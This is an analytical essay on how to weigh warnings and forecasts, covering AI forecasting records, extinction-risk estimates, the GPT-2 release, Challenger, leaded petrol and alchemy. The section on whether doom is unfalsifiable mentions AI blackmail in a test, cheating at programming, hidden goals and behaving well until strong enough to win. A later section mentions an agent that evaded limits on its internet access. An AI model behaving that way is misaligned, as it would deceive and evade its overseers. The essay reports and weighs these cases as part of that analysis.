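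Kahneman and Klein summarise this as a failure to beat untrained newspaper readers. That is a little unfair, because the people who matched the experts were mostly other experts forecasting outside their own fields, and a group of undergraduates did clearly worse. Kahneman and Klein also conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because so much depends on accidents. As an example, they ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

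Forecasting over shorter periods is possible. Tetlock's experts beat chance about a year ahead, though their advantage had mostly disappeared by three to five years. In 2011 he and Barbara Mellers entered a team of volunteers in a four-year tournament organised by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how they picked the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, and put them in teams that beat even the intelligence analysts.

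Tournament questions are much tidier than most questions people care about. They have deadlines and clear answers, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out, and most concern the next year or two. According to a review by Luke Muehlhauser, cited in the forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, nobody has good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over decades.

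Tetlock's results are therefore a reason to distrust confident forecasts about politics in 2050. They are weaker evidence about engineers' forecasts of their own technology, which he did not study. They also don't favor reassuring forecasts over alarming ones, because experts who can't foresee disasters also can't rule them out.

### Calibration, with an example

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 50 events, about ten of them should happen. If 25 happen, the probabilities were much too low.

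A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and Anna gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben says 90% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. He says 15% on the other 80, and it rains on 12. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben can help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ben has better resolution, which means he gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

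*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) treats calibration and resolution as the two main parts of the Brier score. The score is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, so Ben, at 0.12, did better than Anna, at 0.21.

Scoring forecasters against past outcomes works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent disasters. There is a 37% chance that none of them happens. In that case, a critic who said 0% every time would get a perfect score and look like the better forecaster until the first disaster.

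### The early record in AI

AI research began with a forecast that failed. In 1955 four scientists proposed a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College the following summer. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined this forecast as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They argue that it looked reasonable at the time, since few people knew more about computing than the four scientists, but was badly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no standing in the field, did better in the 1960s when he argued that its methods would soon reach their limits.

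Another of the five cases was the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who published a long list of predictions for 2009 in 1999. Volunteers judged roughly four in ten of them true or mostly true. Kurzweil himself put the figure at 86%, which is a good reason to prefer outside graders.

Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. AI Impacts later traced that second finding to a spreadsheet error, and both men accepted the correction.

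The pioneers of AI mostly expected advances too soon, though their famous predictions are a biased sample because people remember the bold ones. In 1957 two of them, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the champion, but in 1997, after forty years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

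### Scoring recent forecasts of AI progress

By 2022 many forecasters were making the opposite mistake. From June to October that year the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI's performance on tests, and the institute compared what happened with the probabilities that each group had given it. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*:

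| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four questions were independent, these results would be about 65 times more probable under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. But the same wave of progress drove all four results, so the experts' real advantage is much smaller.

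It may also partly reflect a general faith in technology. The experts expected green technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a rule that assumed no change.

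Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people, mostly junior. Most were worried about AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were too low on a test of hacking skill, where they forecast 62% and the result was 82%, and a little too high on a test of programming. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the total was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did. Worried people can therefore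 forecast AI's abilities well and still misjudge how the world will respond.

Some AI forecasts have predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI automate programming in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI then kills everyone. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by two of the scenario's writers, estimated that progress on the quantities they had predicted was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule, and OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff as well, the estimate moved to between mid-2028 and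 mid-2030.

They were grading their own work, but they don't seem to have been lenient. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% or 84%, depending on the kind of average, but they rejected this method because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. The grading covers only 2025, though, when the scenario's events were still fairly ordinary.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This record is hard to interpret without stated probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if each forecast had a 20% chance of coming true, but poor if each had an 80% chance.

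### The gap over extinction

The same tournament in 2022 asked about catastrophe, which it defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. These are the median estimates for the period up to 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

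The experts in the first two rows are AI specialists, and they rated extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, changed neither group's forecasts much.

The institute checked whether participants who forecast better in the short run gave different estimates of long-run risk. Those who had been more accurate on the 38 resolved questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates, and every correlation was close to zero. The check was weak, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI and participants differed little in accuracy. Still, neither side can claim that its record on short-run questions supports its view of extinction.

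The superforecasters' larger errors on AI count somewhat against their low figure, to the extent that it depended on slow progress. In another of the institute's surveys, their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 0.225%, rising to 1% if they assumed that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070. This suggests that expecting slow progress explains part of the gap. The rest must come from their views about what powerful AI would do, and test scores cannot show whether those views are right.

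Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when any embarrassing feedback was far off. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Carissa Véliz similarly told The Irish Times that predictions are partly "wishful". But someone who honestly believes that the danger begins only with much stronger AI would produce the same pattern of forecasts, so it is not good evidence of bias.

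The sample has problems too. Readers and participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the median estimate of the probability of extinction roughly a millionfold. The format of the question probably has less effect on people with settled views, but nobody has shown how much less. The 3% is best read as the opinion of a particular group of specialists in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

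### GPT-2, a warning that could be checked

Some warnings of harm from AI can be checked within a year or two. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords). OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the following months. In August two computer scientists who had recently studied at Brown University released their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

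The warning about GPT-2 can be tested much better than most warnings that lead to precautions, because the precaution ended and anyone could then download the model. No flood of fake news followed. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, since good fake text is hard to detect, but the warning about the scale of harm from that model was a false alarm.

OpenAI was right about how language models could be misused, as criminals and propagandists have since used stronger models for the purposes it listed. It had also claimed less than people remember, describing the staged release as an experiment and giving no probability of harm. Critics can fairly cite GPT-2 as a case where a developer overestimated the real-world effects of its current model. But the case is poor evidence about later models, whose greater ability was the reason for concern.

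### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the best-known argument that AI will cause human extinction can't be checked. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which claims that training produces AIs with strange goals of their own, and that these AIs would kill everyone as a side effect once they were powerful enough.

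Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also predicts something about present systems, not for a murderous superintelligence as proof. They think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fails this test. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office might also be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

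They also discuss the book's examples of AI misbehaviour, which include blackmail in a test, cheating at programming and a chatbot that praised Hitler. They say these are all recognisably human vices and so count against the idea of alien goals. That seems right, but it is not very reassuring. A superhuman machine with human vices could still be dangerous, and an AI that cheats has failed to adopt the goal its makers intended, whether or not people cheat too.

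Some of the disagreement is about how much a model's behaviour should count as evidence. Suppose researchers would catch a model in serious sabotage 20% of the time if the theory were true and 2% of the time if it were false. Catching one would multiply the odds that the theory is true by ten. Catching none would lower them only slightly, to about 0.82 times their previous value (0.80/0.98). So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat bad behaviour as strong evidence for the theory and good behaviour as weak evidence against it. But good behaviour is still some evidence, and it would add up over many careful searches that found nothing.

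Defenders of the book's argument also reply that no present AI could survive without people or defeat them, so even one with hostile goals would gain nothing by attacking now. If so, the theory predicts that AIs will behave well until one is strong enough to win. Building a superintelligence with current methods and surviving would refute the theory, but nobody who took it seriously would agree to try. The claim is therefore falsifiable in principle but of little use to anyone who has to decide before such a test.

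Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through a middle stage in which people can find and fix faults, rather than face a single, sudden test. They compare AIs at this stage to Microsoft, which is too powerful to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world. Developers have already made language models far more obedient by finding and fixing faults. The argument depends on whether an AI's behaviour while it is weak is a good guide to its behaviour once it is strong.

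Researchers can test parts of that now. They can train models towards a chosen goal and see what the models pursue in unfamiliar settings, or compare how a model behaves when it can and can't tell that it is being tested. If the behaviour stayed the same as models became more capable, the case for worrying about hidden goals would be much weaker. Barnett and colleagues' optimism can be tested too. They expect repeated correction to keep making AI safer, so they should become less confident if serious faults return in each new generation after developers have tried to remove them. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is one case to examine for this.

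## The source of a warning: closeness to the work, interests and independence

Nobody's forecasting record settles the argument about extinction, so people often judge a warning by the person who gives it. This makes some sense, because Mazur found that health warnings from working scientists were right more than twice as often as those from officials or citizens' groups. But scientists differ in how well they know a technology, what they stand to gain, and whether they reached their opinions independently.

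### The night before the *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past two rubber rings, called O-rings, that were meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching because they feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time.

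The forecast for the launch was 26°F (−3°C). Part of the engineers' evidence came from a shuttle flight in January 1985, when the seals were at an estimated 53°F (12°C), the coldest until then. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, inspected the boosters afterwards and found that gas had got past the first ring in two joints and burned the grease behind it black. The engineers had also squeezed a ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. A booster joint has to seal in a fraction of a second.

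Some of the evidence counted against the warning. Gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, though much less of it, and the seals had held in four test firings on the ground at 47 to 50°F.

The engineers faxed 13 charts to NASA, some of them handwritten, and recommended by telephone that no shuttle fly with its seals below 53°F. None of the charts plotted damage against temperature for every flight. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness", according to the Presidential Commission's report on the accident. This was an odd demand from NASA, because its own assessments of the shuttle's overall risk were qualitative, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* points out.

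George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers approved the launch. The officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute.

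Lund later testified that he and his colleagues had always had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly. That evening they found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. Forty years later, Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer on the call, said in an NPR interview carried by The Public's Radio that such proof was impossible. He said the engineers had claimed only that the risk was much higher.

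The engineers could have made a stronger case with data that already existed, but they did not have all the past temperatures that night, and nobody at NASA or Thiokol had compared the temperatures of flights with and without seal damage. The managers looked only at flights with damaged seals, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, so temperature seemed not to matter. The Presidential Commission later added the undamaged flights and found that seals were damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.

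Statisticians later estimated that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure was at least 13% at 31°F and about 2% at 60°F. Even with a perfect chart, the engineers could not have shown that the seals would fail, because the seals would probably have held, but a 13% chance of killing the crew was still an excellent reason to wait for a warmer day.

### Closeness and certainty

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing even one over those flights would have been about 0.13%.

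Managers had treated the earlier successful flights as evidence of safety. But by the 3/n rule that applied to DNA experiments, 24 flights without a disaster rule out only a risk above about 12% per flight. A range safety officer had compiled a better guide, a count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100 for each rocket.

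People who design a machine know it well, but they also have a reason to believe that it works, so they don't always judge it best. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the space shuttle's main engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers said 1 in 300, and an outside consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Similarly, when a test in 1977 showed that the shuttle's booster joint opened under pressure instead of closing, engineers at Thiokol, which designed the joint, thought it unimportant. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable.

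The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a related pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. The people who built and tested guidance systems were fairly uncertain about their results because they knew how many assumptions had gone into each one. People who opposed the missiles or backed a rival technology were very uncertain. The most confident were users committed to the technology who relied on the results without having produced them. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

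He sketched the curve from interviews, not measurements, but the shuttle managers fit it well. They had read summaries of seal damage for years and approved each flight, while Boisjoly had seen the black grease. In AI, the committed users would include investors and executives who see benchmark scores and sales but rarely watch a model misbehave in testing. Their confidence that a model is safe deserves less weight than that of someone who runs the tests. The trough doesn't show who is right, though, because an outsider's doubts can come from hostility as easily as from knowledge.

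Closeness also counts for less when the dangerous machine does not exist yet. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out, *Challenger*'s engineers had designed the part they expected to fail. AI researchers have a less direct link to the risk they describe. Those who work with today's models every day deserve a good deal of trust about how those models behave, but nobody has that kind of experience with a superintelligence.

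### Leaded petrol

Thiokol's managers had a customer to please, but they had much less interest in the launch than the companies that sold leaded petrol had in their product. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 the compound killed five workers at a refinery in New Jersey and made about 35 others seriously ill. The following May the US Surgeon General called a conference on whether it was safe.

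Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American authority on lead poisoning at work, argued that factories could control their lead dust but nobody could control it along every road. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Neither had a commercial stake in leaded petrol, but both were reasoning from what lead did to painters and factory workers, and could not show that exhaust fumes had harmed anyone in the street.

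The industry's representatives answered that the deaths were a manufacturing problem, which they could fix, and that the country needed the fuel. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who advised the manufacturers, said that opinions were no reason to discard such a valuable product, and that the companies would stop if someone showed them actual harm. A government committee examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, over a few months. It reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might give a different result and asked for further research at public expense.

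The government did not pay for that research, so the companies did. For about forty years they funded Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati, which did most of the American work on lead in the general population. Kehoe found lead in people who lived far from traffic and concluded that it was natural and that the body got rid of it safely. But his comparison group in rural Mexico ate from lead-glazed pottery. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to measure tiny traces of lead while working out the age of the Earth, argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. Between 1976 and 1980, lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the decline of lead in petrol. By then, more than fifty years after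 the conference, the evidence of harm was strong. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) lists leaded petrol among cases where there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier. That is surely right for the 1960s but less obvious for 1926, when the committee had seen few signs of harm. The committee could still reasonably have asked for a delay until someone independent had investigated for longer.

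Kehoe may have believed everything he said, but everyone relied on a laboratory that had little reason to look for harm. Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, independent laboratories would find and publish evidence of it 80% of the time, and the seller's laboratory 20% of the time. If it isn't real, neither would report any evidence of it. When independent laboratories report nothing, the probability of danger falls to 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. When only the seller's laboratory has looked and it reports nothing, the probability falls to 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. Decades of reassurance from Cincinnati should therefore have reduced people's concern only slightly.

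### Why would a company warn about its own product?

The lead industry reassured the public about its product, as one would expect. Executives at AI companies instead warn that their product could be catastrophic, and critics have suggested ways this might benefit the companies. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told reporters that doom scenarios help the companies "recruit certain types of folks", according to Gulf News. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* criticises, said that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Science and Culture Today makes nearly the opposite charge, that the panic would give AI companies the powers of government. Its main example is a proposal by Bill Gates, but in the passage it quotes, Gates wanted a public process, not the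 companies, to decide.

The charge about recruitment is plausible but compatible with sincerity, since a company that believed in the danger would also want to hire people who worry about it. The charges about regulation are harder to assess because they point in opposite directions. A company might well want rules that burden its smaller rivals while it avoids the rest, and we can check this by looking at which rules it supports. Amodei has asked for audits, outside evaluators and speed limits, all of which would bind Anthropic as well. Support for such rules is better evidence of sincerity than a general statement of concern, though large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones.

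People outside the companies have interests too. Science and Culture Today quotes Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, who thinks people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars.

Arguing about what people might gain rarely gets far, because almost any statement benefits someone. It is more useful to ask how probable an act would be if the speaker believed the warning, and how probable if they didn't. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the answer varies:

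| Act | Probability if the speaker believes the warning | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee signs an open letter and stays | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| An employee resigns and gives up shares | 2% | 0.1% | 20 |
| A company pauses training after a public incident | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| A company keeps building stronger models | 85% | 99% | 0.86 |

Most people who believe a warning don't resign, but resigning is still evidence of belief because people who don't believe the warning would resign far less often. The last row concerns the common objection that companies which really feared extinction would stop. Their carrying on is only weak evidence against their sincerity, because a company that was afraid might also carry on if it thought less careful rivals would otherwise win.

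### Resignations and pauses

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation helped to start the dispute of September 2026, had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, according to Huamani (2026). At Anthropic he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and he said he left because of the prospect of self-improving AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

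This is good but imperfect evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which might rise if alarm about AI makes the industry look powerful, or fall if it leads governments to slow the industry down. His post also had more than 115 million views, and some people would give up a lot of money for that much attention. It seems unlikely that he planned it that way, and a likelihood ratio well above 1 in favor of his sincerity is reasonable.

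He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. He did not claim to reveal a hidden fault, so his resignation is evidence of what he believes but adds very little evidence about the technology.

Other resignations are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning of danger from AI and from "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to Northeast Herald's *World in peril* (2026). Someone might write that letter without thinking AI was especially likely to kill everyone.

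The companies lost time by pausing, and time is valuable in a race. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and in September it announced a wider pause after an agent got around limits on its internet access. But a company that cared only about lawsuits, customers and investigations would also have had good reasons to pause. Ethyl, the company that marketed tetraethyl lead, suspended sales in May 1925 while the government committee investigated, then resumed them the next year after a favourable report. A pause would be much stronger evidence of sincerity if no public incident had forced it and competitors were still training.

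None of this shows that the warnings are accurate. As far as anyone can tell, Ehrlich sincerely expected famine and Sagan sincerely expected the monsoon to fail. AI companies employ thousands of people, and a few of them would probably come to believe in a catastrophe whether or not one was likely. Evidence of sincerity removes one reason to dismiss a warning, but the argument still has to be right. Self-interest would not make a warning false either, since the returns to AI research would be no lower if Amodei turned out to have profited from every warning he gave.

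### How many opinions are 1,100 signatures?

The roughly 1,100 signatures on the open letter of July 2026 are weaker evidence the more likely the signatories are to make the same mistakes.

Suppose n people each estimate the same quantity, and their errors have variance σ² (the average squared error, if they are right on average). Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. This r has nothing to do with the returns to research in Chan and colleagues' argument. To find the variance of the group's average, we add up n terms for the individual errors and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs, and divide by n²:

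variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m fully independent people would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,100 people, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of independent opinions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
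| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 |

Averaging people's opinions removes the mistakes they make separately but not the ones they share. If r is the correlation between any two people's errors, a group of any size is worth at most 1/r independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, eleven hundred people count as about two, and another thousand signatures would add almost nothing.

Nobody has measured the correlation for AI researchers, and 0.5 is only an example. The true value is probably well above zero, because they read the same papers, use similar models and talk to each other at work. It may be lower between companies than within them. If the signatories came in equal numbers from four companies, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each company and none between them, they would count as about eight independent estimates. The formula is also for numerical estimates, but the signatories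 only agreed that governments should have tools to slow AI down, and they could still differ widely about the danger.

The same arithmetic applies to critics. If ten columnists borrow their lists of failed prophecies from one another, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as fewer than two independent columnists. A sceptical economist and a worried biologist who reached the same conclusion from different evidence could count for more than all ten.

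### Who chooses to study the danger

Many people go into AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students believe the danger is serious, and half of those 100 take jobs in AI safety, along with 1% of the other 900. Of the field's 59 new researchers, 50 (85%) think the danger is serious, compared with 10% of the original students, even though none of them has yet learned anything new about AI. A survey of such a field mostly measures who joined it. The 2022 forecasting tournament has the same problem, since many of its experts had links to effective altruism.

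People who dismiss the danger also self-select. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy is unlikely to spend ten years studying how to control it, so the people who know the arguments best are mostly those who found them convincing at the start. Those who expect AI to go well are also more likely to found AI companies, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu did. Inside the companies, resignations like Coxon's remove some of the most worried people, so the remaining staff look calmer even if nobody has changed their mind.

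Selection into a field can't explain why someone changes their mind after joining it, so such changes are stronger evidence than long-held opinions. Some are more persuasive than others. Curtiss argued for stricter limits on recombinant DNA in 1974 and for looser ones three years later, but looser rules also suited his research. Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly safely and became more worried in 2026, but so did many of the people around him. Drexler's retreat is more persuasive because he gave up the warning about runaway machines that had helped make him famous. The equivalent in AI would be a prominent safety researcher who concluded from new experiments that the danger was small, or a founder who had mocked the fears and then shut down a profitable company because of them.

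## What alchemists claimed and what they feared

An eminent scientist's warning can rest on very little evidence. In 1676 Isaac Newton advised in a letter that a chemical recipe should stay secret because it might, under certain conditions, do "immense dammage to the world". The recipe came from alchemy, whose best-known aim was transmutation, changing one chemical element into another, especially cheap metals into gold. Physicists have since achieved transmutation and used it to make material for nuclear weapons, so the letter can look prophetic. Whether it was depends on what alchemists knew and what Newton wrote.

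### Laboratory work with a mistaken theory

Newman (2015) argues in *The Problem of Alchemy* that most mid-twentieth-century historians were wrong to dismiss alchemy as magic. In the seventeenth century "alchemy" and "chymistry" meant much the same thing, and covered refining ores, making acids and pigments, distilling alcohol and preparing medicines as well as trying to make gold. The chemist Robert Boyle looked for a way to transmute metals for much of his adult life. Even Spinoza, a sceptical philosopher, travelled to see a silversmith who had vouched for a supposed transmutation.

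Alchemists thought metals were compounds and so could be altered. Newton wrote that metals grew in the earth and changed over time from one substance into another. According to an eighteenth-century treatise reproduced by Project Gutenberg, most alchemists held that mercury was the common matter of all metals. They thought that if someone could purge it of an impurity that was hard to remove, gold would dissolve in it and the gold's "seed" would multiply. On this theory, making gold meant speeding up something nature already did.

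Everyday experience gave the theory some support. Iron left in water containing dissolved copper becomes coated with copper, and refiners often got silver out of lead ore. The copper and silver were there from the start, but that was far from obvious to people who had no reliable list of elements.

Alchemists usually wrote their recipes in code. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, the god Vulcan catches his wife Venus and her lover Mars in a net. George Starkey, an American alchemist who taught Boyle, read the story as a recipe in which Vulcan stood for fire, Mars for the iron used to refine antimony from its ore, and Venus for copper. The recipe produces a purple alloy of antimony and copper with a netlike pattern on its surface. Newton made the alloy too. He also compiled a 96-folio index of such cover names and tested his guesses about their meaning in the laboratory.

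Some of the stranger recipes also work. Lawrence Principe, a chemist and historian, prepared a special mercury by Starkey's method, sealed it in glass with gold and heated it until it grew into a branching metallic tree. The tree contained no more gold than Principe had put in, but anyone who saw it in 1670 could reasonably have thought that metals grow.

Nobody ever made new gold this way. The best chemists in Europe began to give up in the 1720s, though Newman points out they kept the same apparatus and much the same theory of matter. He suggests gold-making may have lost its standing because it had become too popular. So chemists seem to have dropped the goal without a decisive experiment against it. Centuries of failure were good evidence that furnaces and acids would not make gold, but they could not rule out every other method.

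### The Act against multiplying gold

In January 1404 the English Parliament made it a felony to "multiply gold or silver" or to "use the craft of multiplication". The one-sentence provision, printed in *5 Henry 4 c.4*, gives no reason. Koladis (2023), writing for the Law Library of Congress, says it was meant to prevent counterfeit coins and a debased currency. Earth Magazine's *England prohibits Alchemy* adds that alchemists' gold might have funded the king's enemies. Henry IV did have enemies, and the parliamentary record in *Anno quinto Henrici quarti* shows that the session opened with a speech about Welsh rebels, a French landing on the Isle of Wight and the recent revolt of Henry Percy. Both explanations are plausible, but they are later inferences.

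Alchemists could have flooded the market with artificial gold only if transmutation worked, but they could counterfeit gold with any alloy good enough to fool a buyer. The National Archives' *The Alchemist's Tale* describes the trial of William de Brumley, a chaplain who tried to sell four counterfeit coins to the Master of the Royal Mint. He had made them from gold, silver and various chemicals by what he called the art of alchemy, and the Mint had already bought some of his metal for 18 shillings. Members of Parliament therefore had as much reason to ban alchemy if they thought every alchemist was a fraud as if they thought one might succeed, so the Act is weak evidence that they expected anyone to make real gold.

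Later kings worried less about alchemy when the gold would be theirs. From the 1440s Henry VI licensed alchemists, including his own physicians, to work despite the Act, because he needed money for his wars. He also appointed commissions of experts to test whatever the alchemists discovered.

Parliament repealed the ban in 1689. According to British History Online's *William and Mary, 1688*, people had become skilled at refining metals and extracting gold and silver from ores, but worked abroad for fear of prosecution. The new Act required them to take all the gold and silver they extracted to the Mint in the Tower of London, which would pay its full value and turn it into money. By then Parliament evidently wanted more gold in the country and did not fear having too much.

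Baez writes in *Puzzle 17* that Boyle fought for the repeal because he was trying to make gold himself, and cites Newton as the source for Boyle's part in it. Newton mentioned Boyle's role in a letter to the philosopher John Locke in August 1692, some months after Boyle's death. Locke had just sent Newton two alchemical recipes from Boyle's papers, according to the Newton Project's *Catalogue Entry* for Locke's letter. Newton was well placed to know, but Parliament's stated reason for the repeal concerned refining and did not mention transmutation.

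The ban lasted 285 years. It prevented no flood of artificial gold, since nobody could make any, though it may have deterred some counterfeiters.

### Mercury that grew hot in the hand

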